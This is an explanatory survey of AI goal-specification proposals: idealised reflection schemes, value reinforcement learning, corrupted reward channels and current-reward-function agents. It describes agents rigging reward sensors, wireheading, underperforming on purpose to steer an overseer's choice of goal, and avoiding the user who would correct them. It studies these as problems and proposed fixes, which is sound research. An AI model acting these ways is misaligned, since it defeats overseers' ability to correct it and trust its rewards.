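The formula doesn't specify how to build an AI that follows it. Programmers could write it into an idealised planner like AIXI in place of the reward sum, but a neural network trained by reward has no equivalent place to insert it. Suppose trainers reward a network whenever graders judge that the person would endorse its answer on reflection. As with the two cleaning robots trained with no cloth within reach, the reward doesn't favour a network that aims for the person's conclusion over one that aims for the graders' verdict. The second would even score higher wherever the graders are wrong.

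Early writers on the subject mostly assumed an AI that would not have this problem. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper by Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm, states that its advanced AI is not a reinforcement learner, since such an agent may hijack its own reward function, but an AI with a utility function over states of affairs. In Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky returned to his proposal and described it as running on top of an AI that does what its instructors mean, which in turn runs on top of a system that can learn goals. He advised against trying any of this with a first AI, which should do some limited task instead.

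### Whether the definition picks out the right thing

Christiano claimed only that his proposal was, as far as he knew, the first precise goal that an AI could pursue without restrictions and without obviously terrible consequences. He did not consider it an adequate solution, and some of his reasons for doubt are in *Hazards for formal specifications*, which he published four months earlier, in December 2011.

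If the universe runs on simple laws, the shortest program that reproduces recordings of a person may simulate the whole universe and then specify where in it the recordings are found. Such a program contains no separate model of the person that could be moved into a virtual library with unlimited computers. Someone would have to define how to extract the person from the simulated universe, and the recordings don't determine that.

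The program might also describe a world in which a far more powerful agent is simulating the person. This agent could reproduce everything in the recordings and then, once the hypothetical reflection begins, supply whatever conclusions it liked. An agent that expected someone to write such a definition would have a reason to run this simulation. Christiano thought that changing the measure of simplicity might solve individual problems among these, but he saw no ready general solution.

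One reply is that a slightly wrong model of a brain soon makes wildly wrong predictions, so detailed recordings should quickly eliminate the wrong models. This works well against accidental errors, but it doesn't help against a manipulator who designs a simulation to match the recordings and depart from the real person only where there are no recordings.

The AI's own reasoning is another source of doubt. To estimate $U$, the AI has to understand roughly what the definition is for, as a human reader does. If it also weights possible worlds by simplicity, as AIXI does, it might conclude that it is inside a simulation, perhaps one whose maker has odd motives. It might then draw very different conclusions about how to act than its designers expected.

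Christiano later treated the boxed model of a brain as unnecessary but kept the part of the proposal that defines a person's considered view as what they would conclude in a favourable setting. Without the boxed model, the worries about short programs matter less, but the worries about the reflection remain.

### Whether the AI could influence the reflection

An AI that maximises $U$ would do better if the person settled on a $U$ that is easy to satisfy. The AI can't talk to a hypothetical person, but the person has huge computing power and knows that an AI will act on their answer, so they may try to predict that AI. Their answer then depends partly on what the AI is like. Some decision theorists call this acausal control, meaning influence through being predicted, without any signal passing between them.

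Suppose the person is choosing between a demanding goal, on which the AI could score at most 0.6, and an easy one, on which it could score 1. If the person predicts that the AI will do its best either way, they choose the demanding goal and the AI scores 0.6. If they predict that it would pursue the demanding goal badly but the easy one well, they may choose the easy goal, and the AI scores 1. A capable AI might work this out and become one that would pursue the demanding goal badly.

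When readers of an early version of the proposal raised this, the answer was that the person's program should neither take input from the AI nor simulate it. The person already has to avoid running other dangerous AIs inside the reflection, so this is not a new kind of precaution. But they will be tempted to break the rule, because the natural way to check a goal before giving it to the AI is to see what the AI would do with it. The same answer included the expectation that the person would let the AI in once they were powerful enough to do so safely. So the protection depends on the hypothetical person's caution and judgement, and nothing in the mathematics enforces it.

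One critic overstated the problem by treating it as an objection to indirect normativity as a whole, because the AI gains by threatening to do badly only if the person gives way. If the person would choose the demanding goal regardless, an AI that pursues it badly scores perhaps 0.1 where an honest one scores 0.6, so the AI has no reason to be the first kind. It is less clear whether a person could keep to this policy through centuries of reflection while predicting an AI that may be much cleverer than they are.

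### Whose reflection, and for how long

Someone has to choose whose reflection to model, the age at which it starts, the surroundings and how long it lasts. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* argues that each of these choices looks technical but is moral. For example, a hungry person thinks less clearly and is less generous, which is a reason to leave hunger out of the model. But people's ability to suffer also seems to be part of what makes them care about others, which is a reason to keep hunger in. Over centuries of simulated thought, such a small difference could lead to a very different utility function.

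The choices may matter less than this suggests. If good values stand out clearly enough, almost anyone who thinks for long enough will find them, wherever they start. The post describes this as possible but too uncertain to risk the future on. If the person ends up with a function that is only close to the right one, an AI that maximises it may produce a world that scores extremely well on the function but badly on what people care about.

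Christiano's scheme also needs to start with a person wise enough to improve, and nobody knows how wise that is. A foolish person with a vast computer might only become more convinced of their mistakes. Even a sensible person might do badly after a few decades with only copies of themselves, or be persuaded by a wrong argument. People can describe such failures in advance and would reject the results, so "whatever the process outputs" can't be what they mean by good values. The output could still be a useful goal for an AI, as long as the failures are unlikely. A goal that designers wrote directly would also contain their mistakes, without any further reflection that might find them.

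Yudkowsky's proposal avoids having one person decide for everyone, so it has to handle disagreement between people. Arbital's page treats most disagreement as harmless. If extrapolated people agree that they don't want to die but disagree about pizza toppings, the AI should keep them alive and let them choose their own toppings. The difficult case is if 90 per cent of people, even after ideal reflection, would happily create artificial people and mistreat them. For this case, the page suggests that the AI first work out what everyone would want, then work out what the project's contributors alone would want and give them a single yes-or-no vote on the first result. If they vote no, the AI repeats the extrapolation without the parts of people that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had the power. If they vote no again, the AI shuts down.

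The method of combining people's wishes also matters. Under one method, people negotiate, and if talks fail, a randomly chosen person decides everything. Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with noticing how a small group of spiteful people could exploit this rule. Suppose 1 per cent of people truly want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. If talks fail, the others' expected value is $0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$, which is worse than nothing. They would give up the whole future to avoid that lottery, so the 1 per cent can demand all of it. Yudkowsky accepted this as a decisive reason not to use the rule, and added that anyone who might miss such a problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliable enough to implement the proposal.

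It is also not obvious who should count. The page proposes including everyone now alive, because this boundary is simple and excludes nobody who could object. A commenter replied that the rich might want weight in proportion to their present influence, traditionalists might want to include the dead, and parents might want to include future generations. Giving everyone equal weight would also take influence away from the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs.

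### The cost of working it out

Some early readers saw the construction as a detour. They asked why researchers who can't work out what an AI should value would define the answer in terms of imaginary researchers on imaginary computers. The reply is that the definition is useful immediately, because an AI with weak hardware could start out with this goal, act on rough guesses about $U$, and refine them as it became more capable.

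However, rough guesses may not be enough for the AI. If it needs a precise estimate of $U$, it might turn a large part of the universe into computers to get one. In the wetland example, the AI knew that getting more information would lose it 1 point, so it could weigh that loss against the information's value. In general, it would have to measure the loss in terms of $U$, which it doesn't know. Very detailed simulations might also contain people who can suffer, and the AI would be creating them before it knew whether doing so was terrible according to $U$.

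### Later versions

Christiano moved towards simpler designs. *Superintelligence 21* quotes his proposal for an approval-directed agent, which estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. The overseer judges the next action instead of setting a goal for the whole future. In chess, this agent makes the moves the overseer would think good, which may not be the best ones. Christiano expected it to have most of the benefits of a goal-directed agent while being easier to define and less sensitive to errors. In *Indirect decision theory*, however, he was unsure whether scoring actions could fully replace scoring the worlds they lead to.

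He also replaced the centuries of solitary thought with a chain of short consultations. In Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, a person answers a question with the help of a machine that perfectly imitates how she would answer anything she asks it. The imitated person has such a machine too, and so on without end. To decide whether a policy is fair, she might ask one copy about its effects on the poor and another about its history, and each copy could divide its own question further. Christiano considered this the best precise model of a person's "enlightened judgment" then available, though he still called it problematic.

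June Ku's MetaEthical.AI tries to calculate values directly from the brain, without imagining anyone reflecting in a room. According to the abstract of *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong*, Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete causal model of the world, including the brains in it. The AI first works out which decision algorithm a brain implements, then what the brain's concepts refer to in the world. According to *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*, a brain's rational utility function is the one its own algorithm would reach by making better decisions about what to value, without "unrelated distortions". A smoker who wishes not to crave cigarettes would presumably lose the craving.

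The difficulty is deciding which changes are distortions. A reader asked Ku how anyone could measure this, and without an answer the definition relies on the kind of judgement it was supposed to supply. In the online discussion of Ku's talk, a commenter preferred Christiano's 2012 design because it takes fewer positions on what morality is. The same commenter worried that people's moral views depend heavily on the status games they happen to be playing, and that some of those games make people want to shield their views from further reflection.

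Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval, or QACI, adapts Christiano's approach by replacing the recorded brain with one real day. The AI's program begins by sending a large random file, the question, to its user's computer. The rest of the AI starts to run only after the user has thought about the question for a day and sent back an answer. The AI's goal refers to the answers the user would have sent to different questions. The first hypothetical question might ask for a utility function that represents human values. The next would contain the user's reply and ask for improvements, and the chain would end when a reply began with an agreed phrase followed by a finished piece of mathematics. A chain of 36,500 such days is a century of work, though each day's user knows only what the previous one wrote down. The user's day ends before the AI starts, so the AI can't manipulate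 the user directly, but it might still have influence by being predicted.

Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, turned this plan into mathematics. The hard part is again specifying the right thing, here where in the world the question file is and where the answer appears. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* admits that its method for locating and replacing a file would return garbage in most cases. The hope is that the correct cases agree with one another while the garbage is scattered. If one case in 1,000 gave the true answer and the rest were spread evenly over a million wrong ones, the true answer would still have about 1,000 times the weight of any other. This assumes that the errors are random, but a powerful agent that wanted a particular wrong answer to win, like the simulators Christiano worried about in 2011, would need to control only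 slightly more than one case in 1,000.

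## Value reinforcement learning, which treats reward as evidence

Defining a goal by idealised reflection removes reward from the goal, but it loses the main convenience of reward: an owner can direct an agent just by scoring its results. Everitt and Hutter tried to keep this convenience with value reinforcement learning, in which the agent receives rewards as usual but treats them as evidence about a utility function it doesn't know. It is a version of Dewey's value learners in which the evidence is the reward signal.

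### From the true utility to the number the agent receives

Everitt and Hutter's model covers one action followed by one reward. The agent takes an action $a$, which leads to a world state $s$. A person or program called the principal scores the state with the true utility function $u^*$. This score, $\check r = u^*(s)$, is the inner reward. In chess, the principal could be a referee who awards 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for anything else.

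The agent sees only the observed reward $r = d_s(\check r)$, where the delusion function $d_s$ describes how the agent's sensor transforms the inner reward $\check r$. A working sensor passes the inner reward on unchanged. If the agent has rigged its sensor to read 1, $d_s$ returns 1 whatever the referee awarded. The sensor's condition is part of the state $s$, so one action can change both the chessboard and the sensor.

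The agent has two sets of beliefs. $B$ predicts events: $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that an action leads to a state, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the sensor will then read $r$. These predictions allow for a rigged sensor. $C$ concerns the goal, and $C(u)$ is the agent's prior probability that $u$ is the true utility function. Adding up the probabilities of all the candidates that score a state at $r$ gives the probability that an honest sensor would read $r$ there:

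$$C(r \mid s) = \sum_{u\,:\,u(s)=r} C(u).$$

When a reward arrives, the agent rules out every candidate that disagrees with it and rescales the rest so that their probabilities again add up to 1:

$$C(u \mid s, r) = \frac{C(u)\,[\,u(s)=r\,]}{C(r \mid s)}.$$

The square bracket equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Strictly, the agent should compare each candidate with the inner reward, but it sees only the observed reward. Its update therefore treats every reading as genuine, even one that $B$ predicted because the sensor was rigged.

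### Why learning from reward is not enough

An unconstrained agent of this type values an action by the utility it expects, judged by the beliefs it will hold once the reward has arrived:

$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s) \sum_u C(u \mid s, r)\, u(s).$$

This looks like the objective of an agent that wants utility and uses reward only to find out what has utility. But after the agent has seen the reward $r$, every candidate it still considers possible scores the state at exactly $r$. The innermost sum is an average of numbers that all equal $r$, so it is $r$ itself, and the formula becomes

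$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_r B(r \mid s)\, r.$$

The unconstrained agent's value function is expected reward, the same as a reward maximiser's, so uncertainty about the goal does not protect it from wireheading. The proof does not cover the case where no candidate goal can explain an observed reward, because the update then divides by zero.

Everitt and Hutter expected similar trouble in any design where the agent learns its goal from a signal it can affect. For instance, an agent that learns its goal by watching a person could doctor its video of them so that the evidence favours an easier goal.

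### Permitting only actions that keep the predictions in agreement

Everitt and Hutter's solution restricts what the agent may do. An action is consistency-preserving if, for every state it might lead to,

$$B(r \mid s) = C(r \mid s) \quad \text{for every reward } r.$$

In other words, the agent's forecast of its sensor reading must match the forecast it would make for an accurate sensor. An action that rigs the sensor to read 1 fails this test unless the agent is already certain that the resulting state is worth 1. The constrained agent chooses the action with the highest $V(a)$ among those that pass.

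Every action that passes is also "expected ethics preserving", which means that the agent's average belief after the reward equals its belief before it:

$$\sum_r B(r \mid s)\, C(u \mid s, r) = C(u).$$

To prove this, replace $B(r \mid s)$ with $C(r \mid s)$, as the test allows. This cancels the denominator of the update and leaves $C(u)\sum_r [\,u(s)=r\,]$. Each candidate gives a state exactly one score, so the remaining sum is 1 and the result is $C(u)$. Putting this into the value function gives

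$$V(a) = \sum_s B(s \mid a) \sum_u C(u)\, u(s).$$

The observed reward no longer appears in the agent's objective. The agent ranks actions by the states they lead to, scored by its present beliefs about the true utility function, so it can't improve a plan by making the evidence favour an easier goal.

The agent can still learn from a particular reward, as the sandwich drone does when it looks at a calendar. Only the average of the agent's updated beliefs, taken over all the rewards it might see, has to match its current beliefs.

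An agent that maximised the last formula directly, without the test, would work if it had only one action to choose. Over a longer life, it would learn nothing if it never changed $C(u)$. If it instead updated $C(u)$ after each reward, its goal would change slightly at every step. Its current goal would then give it a reason to prevent later learning, perhaps by removing its own ability to learn. The constrained agent avoids this conflict because its original value function already scores plans by its later beliefs.

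### The chess example

The chess agent that could gain by losing on purpose shows how the test works. As before, it assigns probability 2/3 to the function that scores a loss at −1 and 1/3 to the one that scores it at +1. It can lose or move to a neutral position, and with either move it can also set its sensor in any way.

| Plan | Reading the agent expects ($B$) | Reading expected from an honest sensor ($C$) | Value to the unconstrained agent | Value to the constrained agent |
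|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, honest sensor | 0 for certain | 0 for certain | 0 | 0 |
| Loss, honest sensor | −1 (probability 2/3) or +1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3) or +1 (1/3) | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Loss, inverted sensor | +1 (2/3) or −1 (1/3) | −1 (2/3) or +1 (1/3) | 1/3 | forbidden |
| Loss, sensor fixed at 1 | +1 for certain | −1 (2/3) or +1 (1/3) | 1 | forbidden |

The unconstrained agent chooses the last plan and loses on purpose. The constrained agent can't choose that plan, because it would expect a reading of 1 with certainty, while an accurate sensor would give 1 only a third of the time. It is still allowed to lose with an accurate sensor, but that is worth less than the neutral position, so it keeps playing.

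A plain reward maximiser would value rigging its sensor in the neutral position just as highly. The unconstrained agent has to lose first because neither candidate gives a neutral position a score of 1, so neither could explain a reading of 1 there. The proof has a gap in this case, and Everitt and Hutter assign a value of 0 to rigging the sensor there.

The paper mistakenly lists an inverted sensor and a sensor fixed at 0 as permitted after a loss. Its own definition permits them only in the neutral position, where an accurate sensor would also read 0. This matters because a loss is worth 1/3 with the inverted sensor, so an agent allowed to choose that plan would lose on purpose.

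### The toy experiment

Everitt and Hutter also tested the design in a small simulation. Each of its 20 states combined one of five situations with one of four kinds of sensor: accurate, inverted, fixed at the lowest reward or fixed at the highest. Rewards took seven possible values, from −3 to 3. The agents could move directly to any state. They considered ten utility functions, including flat lines, slopes and waves, and gave more weight to the simpler ones.

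The reward maximiser always went to a state whose sensor was fixed at 3. The constrained agent first had to work out $C(u)$, so the designers told it two states where the sensor was certain to be accurate. In each of these states, the predicted probability of a reward must equal the total probability of the candidates that assign that reward to the state. Each state therefore gives seven equations for the ten unknown probabilities, and two well-chosen states were enough to recover all ten.

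Under most settings, only states with honest sensors then passed the test. The result confirms that an agent can apply the test in practice when its predictions are good. But the simulated agents started with a correct model of what all four sensors do, which a real agent would have to learn.

### What the constraint leaves open

The proof covers a single action. Everitt and Hutter left longer sequences to later work, and the proof does not rule out a series of individually permitted actions that together steer the agent towards an easier goal.

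The design also assumes that $B$ and $C$ agree wherever the sensor is honest. Designers can try to derive $C$ from $B$ using known honest states, as in the simulation. This works for a short list of candidates, but it is unclear what happens if no set of probabilities over the candidates fits exactly. Designers could instead start from $C$ and specify how each state of the world alters the reward on its way to the agent. But if they could do that, they would hardly need the constraint, because the agent could estimate the inner reward and maximise it directly. Everitt and Hutter feared that such a specification would be too hard to write in most cases, especially when nobody can read the agent's internal representation of the world. Their test only compares probabilities, so designers don't have to list the ways of tampering.

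Read literally, the test is also very strict. It applies to every state an action might lead to, so even a one-in-a-million chance of knocking the sensor loose rules out an action. A cautious agent might find that no action passes, though the design assumes that at least one does. Everitt and Hutter asked whether it would be enough for the two forecasts to match on average over the possible states, but didn't prove that this would be safe.

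A problem also arises if one candidate gives each state whatever score the sensor reads. This candidate agrees with every reading, accurate or rigged, so no reward is evidence against it. If the agent became certain of it, even a sensor fixed at 1 would pass the test. Everitt and Hutter show that the problem disappears if no candidate's scores depend on the condition of the sensor, and they suggest that otherwise candidates like this one may start with too little probability to matter.

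The constraint removes a reason to tamper, but it doesn't guarantee that the sensor is accurate. A sensor that sticks at 0 in the neutral position passes the test, and somebody else might rig the sensor. Everitt and Hutter reply that tampering usually takes deliberate effort, which an agent with nothing to gain wouldn't make. That is reasonable for a planner, but Metoyer's trained grid-world agents are a reason for caution. They had nothing to gain by abandoning their task for the button that reset their needs, yet with a penalty of 0.01 points per press, only 3 of 20 runs solved the task. Raising the penalty to 0.1 restored success in every run.

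### Corrupted reward channels

Value reinforcement learning assumes that a reward sensor stays accurate unless the agent deliberately tampers with it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) drops this assumption. In its model, every state has a true reward and an observed reward, both between 0 and 1, and a state is corrupt if the two differ for any reason. One example is a house robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reads the maximum. Another is a real program for a boat-racing game, which circled a lagoon hitting the same targets for points while losing every race. The paper evaluates an agent by its regret, which is how much less true reward it earns than an agent that knew all the facts from the start.

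Everitt and colleagues prove that if any state may be corrupt in any way, no agent can guarantee good performance, because every agent's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret possible. They pair each world with a mirror world, in which a true reward of 0.9 becomes 0.1 and the corruption changes so that all the readings stay the same. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and the more true reward it earns in one, the less it earns in the other. The robot can't avoid the problem by leaving the shower to bake cakes, because the readings for cakes might be the corrupt ones.

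Their next result bears directly on the idea of reward as evidence. It assumes that only a few states are corrupt, that the agent can move freely and stay where it likes, and that many states have high true reward. The theorem compares a reward maximiser with an agent that maximises expected true reward and uses the readings only as evidence. Even in this easy setting, there are sets of possible worlds where both suffer a worst-case regret per step of

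$$1 - \frac{1}{n},$$

where $n$ is the number of states that might be corrupt. With 100 such states, the agent loses 0.99 of a possible 1 point at every step.

The reward maximiser fails because it prefers a corrupt state with a high reading. The other agent seeks high true reward, but after visiting every state it has to settle in one, and it picks the state whose reading it considers the best evidence of high true reward. In another possible world with exactly the same readings, that state is corrupt and has the lowest true reward, while some other state has a true reward of 1. The agent would behave the same way in that world and would never discover its mistake. The argument requires that the agent's beliefs make one state strictly the best, which is true of almost all priors.

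This result concerns the worst case. The evidence-using agent maximises its average performance over the worlds it considers possible, so no agent can do better on that average. It has the right goal, but it can't determine from its data which readings to trust. Everitt and colleagues conclude that using reward as evidence is "no magic bullet".

Better data can solve the problem. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so the robot has no other reading to compare with the shower's. Suppose the robot could also ask a person in the kitchen how good it is for the robot to stand in the shower. If at most $q$ states are corrupt, a majority vote among reports from more than $2q$ different states gives the true reward. With one corrupt state, three reports are enough, because at least two are correct. A single report is enough if it comes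 from a state known to be safe, such as the lab where engineers built the robot. When the agent can check every state in one of these ways, it learns the true reward function in a finite expected time, and its regret per step falls to zero in the long run.

Everitt and colleagues think an agent could realistically meet these conditions by learning from stories or from careful human evaluations. Watching a person act is a borderline case, because an action mostly gives information about states the person could reach within a few steps. In *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Everitt, Lea and Hutter nevertheless judged that data about human actions is much safer than reward data but still has worrying failure modes.

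The majority vote works only if corruption depends on where the agent is, and not on which state it asks about. This is true of a broken sensor in the shower, but not of a scoring program that overvalues the lagoon, which would return the same wrong value wherever the boat was. This is a reason to distinguish reward hacking from wireheading, as *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* does. It argues that reward hacking of the boat-race type calls for a better specification of the reward, while wireheading calls for a design in which agents cannot control their reward signal.

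If an agent can't cross-check its rewards, it can still do better by choosing less greedily. Everitt and colleagues studied quantilisation, in which the agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward is above some threshold. When high rewards are common and a fraction $f$ of the states are corrupt, a suitable threshold keeps the regret per step below

$$1 - (1 - \sqrt{f})^2.$$

If one state in 1,000 is corrupt, this is about 0.06. Everitt and colleagues also tested the method on a grid with several goal tiles worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile that showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, averaged 0.92 observed reward but only 0.01 true reward. With a threshold of 0.8, the quantilising agent averaged almost the same observed reward and 0.77 true reward. Its results varied widely between runs, which is expected if it sometimes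 picks the corrupt tile and stays there.

### Reward as evidence in people

A related question in philosophy and neuroscience is what in the human mind corresponds to reward. *Evidentialism about Reward* (de Font-Reaulx, 2026) argues that the usual answers fail because they require the same thing to be both a simple, inborn signal that updates what a person values and the person's ultimate goal.

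If reward is just the inborn signal set off by food, sex or injury, then science and love are only means of producing such signals, and the best possible life would be spent pressing a button that produces them. If reward is instead the achievement of goals a person has acquired, such as proving a theorem, it is hard to explain how they acquired those goals, because learning a new goal seems to require a target, and on this view the goals themselves are that target.

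De Font-Reaulx therefore treats the inborn signals as evidence about a hidden quantity, "basic value", which the mind estimates and tries to increase. The comparison is with sight, where a person uses signals from the retina to judge how far away an object is, but the judgement is about the object and not the retina. People can also revise their estimates by reasoning. Someone who wants a doughnut may want it less after reading that it contains 600 calories. The theory doesn't require basic value to exist outside the mind, just as the psychology of a man who devotes his life to holiness is understandable even if nothing is holy.

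On this view, a rational agent wouldn't wirehead, since that would mean deliberately producing misleading evidence about its goal. It would discount any reward signal it had manufactured, as people discount an optical illusion once they know how it works.

Everitt and Hutter's collapse result shows how much this depends on what "rational" means. Their unconstrained agent also treats reward as evidence, but it wireheads because it interprets a rigged reading as genuine. De Font-Reaulx's formal model avoids this by letting the meaning of a signal depend on the agent's action and the state of the world. An agent that knows it pressed the button can then infer that the signal gives no evidence about basic value. But the agent needs a correct model of how its actions affect the signal, and Everitt and Hutter feared designers couldn't supply one.

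De Font-Reaulx also considers a simpler learner that has no such model. It uses temporal-difference learning, a standard method that raises a situation's estimated value when the outcome is better than expected and lowers it when the outcome is worse. Under standard conditions, the estimates still converge on the true values if the signal is right on average, but not if it is systematically misleading. For example, if basic value lies in healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, the learner will keep overvaluing sugar however much experience it has.

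## Judging plans by the current reward function

A proposal that is simpler for designers than value reinforcement learning keeps an ordinary reward function and changes only how the agent uses it. The agent predicts the states that each plan would lead to and scores them all with its current reward function, even if the plan would replace that function. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) calls this current-reward-function optimisation.

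They trace the idea to a design for self-improving software. In *Gödel Machines*, Schmidhuber (2003) described a theoretical program that rewrites any part of its own code as soon as it can prove that the rewrite is useful. It can change its utility function, but only if it can prove that the new function is better according to the old one.

### One subscript in the formula

Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at step $t$, and let $\Theta_t$ be the version of the reward function running at that step. The agent then receives the reward $R(S_t;\Theta_t)$. At step $k$, a standard reinforcement learning agent looks for the plan with the highest expected value of

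$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_t),$$

where $m$ is the last step. A current-reward-function agent instead maximises

$$\sum_{t=k+1}^{m} R(S_t;\Theta_k).$$

Only the subscript on $\Theta$ has changed. Suppose the cleaning robot can edit its scoring program to give 100 points per step regardless of the floor's condition. It would then have no reason to clean. With 100 steps left, a standard agent expects 10,000 points from the edit and 800 from cleaning. A current-reward-function agent calculates how many points its present program would give for the resulting floor. If that floor would have five dirty patches on average, the edit would score 5 points per step, or 500 in total, which is less than the 800 from cleaning, so the robot goes on cleaning.

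Dewey's observation-utility maximiser rejects self-modification for the same reason, but its designers fix the utility function before the agent starts. Here the reward function can change while the agent runs, for instance when the owner corrects a mistake, and the agent then plans with the new version. The designers therefore have to decide how the agent should treat possible changes to its reward function.

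The agent also needs more information than a standard one. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter explain in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering* that it must be able to query the reward function to find out what reward the function would give in states that haven't happened. An alternative is to isolate or encrypt the reward function, but they expect a capable enough agent to find a way around most defences.

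### Rocks and diamonds

The running example in the 2021 paper is a gridworld, a simple game on a grid of squares. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds around by walking into them, and the user wants diamonds, but no rocks, in a goal area. The reward at each step is

$$\Theta_{\text{diamond}} \times (\text{diamonds in the goal area}) + \Theta_{\text{rock}} \times (\text{rocks in the goal area}).$$

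Each of the two parameters has its own tile and flips between −1 and +1 when the agent steps on it. The parameters start reversed, so a rock earns +1 and a diamond −1. If the agent walks over the user's tile, the user resets both parameters to the intended values. The agent can tamper by stepping on a parameter tile, which resembles editing the scoring program, or by avoiding the user's tile, which resembles interfering with the feedback that trains it.

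Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond, and all three fit in the goal area. The table shows the reward three plans would earn per step once the objects are in place.

| Plan | Reward the agent would receive | Score by the initial reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Visit the user, then gather the diamond | 1 | −1 |
| Avoid the user and the parameter tiles, then gather the rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Set both parameters to 1, then gather everything | 3 | 1 |

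A standard agent maximises the reward it will receive, so it sets both parameters to 1 and collects everything.

The second agent judges plans by its initial reward function and also foresees that, if the function changes, its later actions will serve the new one. Visiting the user is a bad plan by the initial function because it ends with a diamond in the goal area. Setting both parameters to 1 is also worse than leaving them alone, because the agent would later collect the diamond as well as the rocks. So it avoids the user and gathers the rocks. Everitt and colleagues call this agent "TI-considering", where TI stands for time-inconsistency, the tendency to prefer different plans at different times. Its behaviour fits Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that agents will want to preserve their goals.

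The third agent, "TI-ignoring", also judges plans by its current reward function, but it plans as if it would keep that function forever. At the start it heads for the rocks, expecting to earn 2 points per step from them whether or not it meets the user on the way. A wall blocks the square to its right and the user stands directly below, so the shortest route runs over the user's tile. The agent takes this route and the user corrects the parameters. From the next step, the agent plans with the corrected function and gathers the diamond.

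This agent is indifferent to correction, so it would not go out of its way to receive it. If the user stood in a far corner, the agent would gather the rocks and never find out that it should not have. An agent that treated the user as a source of information about its goal, as in assistance games, would go to the user to find out. Indifference can also waste effort, because if the correction came late, the agent would have to clear out the rocks it had already pushed into the goal area.

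An agent that is indifferent to the user changing its reward function is also indifferent to changes made by anyone else or by accident. The choice between the two designs therefore depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. If the designers might have got the reward function wrong, letting the user change it seems more important. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a 2016 result that self-modification is harmless when an agent evaluates futures with its current utility function. This result doesn't guarantee that the agent can be corrected, since the TI-considering agent leaves its parameters alone but also avoids the one person who could correct them.

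SARSA, which estimates an action's value from what the agent actually does next, may be naturally TI-considering in some variants. Q-learning, which assumes the agent will next take the action that currently looks best, may be naturally TI-ignoring.

Everitt, Kumar and Hutter also ran an experiment in a related gridworld, borrowing a rule from the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. Words on the grid specified which objects earned reward, and the agent could push those words. Diamonds earned reward at first, but rocks were more plentiful. A standard agent quickly learned to push the reward word so that rocks earned reward, then collect them. The current-reward-function agent learned separately how to gather each kind of object, and pursued whichever one the words currently named. It earned less reward than the standard agent but did much better at collecting diamonds. If it accidentally knocked the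 word out of place, it could switch to rocks, as expected of an agent that ignores possible changes to its goal when planning.

### What the argument assumes

Everitt and colleagues support these examples with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. The agent can have a reason to change something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to its score. For a standard agent, such a path runs from an action to the next reward function and on to the reward. For the TI-ignoring agent, no path leads from later reward functions to the score. For the TI-considering agent, one path remains through the agent's own later actions, so the agent has an incentive to keep those actions in line with its present goal. Because an arrow shows only that an influence is possible, the diagrams can rule out an incentive but can't prove that one exists.

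Leaving out the arrows requires three assumptions. One is that the reward function is private, meaning that it affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other agents can read the function, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. The same problem arises if an owner reads the function and switches off any robot whose function looks wrong, because the function then affects how long the robot runs.

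The reward function must also be uninformative about how the world will develop. Otherwise a TI-considering agent might edit the function to learn something useful from the user's reaction. A TI-ignoring agent doesn't need this assumption, because it plans as if it would never look at later reward functions.

Finally, the reward function must be state-based, meaning its score depends on the state of the world, not on which reward function is running at the time. A function that gave extra reward for every step on which a particular function was installed would give the agent a direct reason to install that function. Dewey had to make a similar exception for utility functions that value self-alteration.

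Everitt and colleagues accept that these assumptions may not fully hold in many settings. Privacy looks the hardest to secure, because people who oversee an AI system have good reason to inspect its reward function and act on what they find.

### Tampering with the inputs

The formula for current-reward-function optimisation applies the reward function to the true state of the world. A real reward function gets only an observation, such as a camera image, and an agent can tamper with the observation instead of the reward function. A self-driving car might find a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to have arrived, and then stop driving. Judging the plan by the current reward function doesn't prevent this, because the current function would reward the false position too. The cleaning robot has the same problem with the cloth over its lens.

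Schmidhuber's self-rewriting machine typically has a utility function equal to the expected sum of its future reward inputs. Judged by that function, replacing it would look bad, but forging the inputs would look excellent. Schmidhuber noted that in some "uninteresting" environments the machine would do best by stimulating its pleasure centre forever, and might delete most of its software, including the part that searches for proofs.

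Everitt and colleagues built a second version of the gridworld for this problem. The agent sees only four nearby squares, and the reward function counts the diamonds in its latest view of the goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond to the agent's view, which stays there as the agent moves, like a picture taped to a camera lens. The plan that yields the most reward is to cover all four squares with fake diamonds and walk to the goal area.

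When the agent and the reward function use the same camera, the agent has some reason to keep it working, because it needs the camera to see where it is going. If they use separate cameras, the agent no longer has this reason, and it can block the reward function's camera while keeping its own view clear.

One remedy is to make the reward depend on the agent's whole history of actions and observations. In the gridworld, the agent could receive reward only if it takes one step up, then moves right, and then stops. Such a reward function exists whenever a fixed sequence of actions reliably completes the task, but a designer who could write it could more easily program the actions directly. A practical version would have to identify success achieved in many different ways, even though the agent can fake the evidence. Dewey left this problem to the designers.

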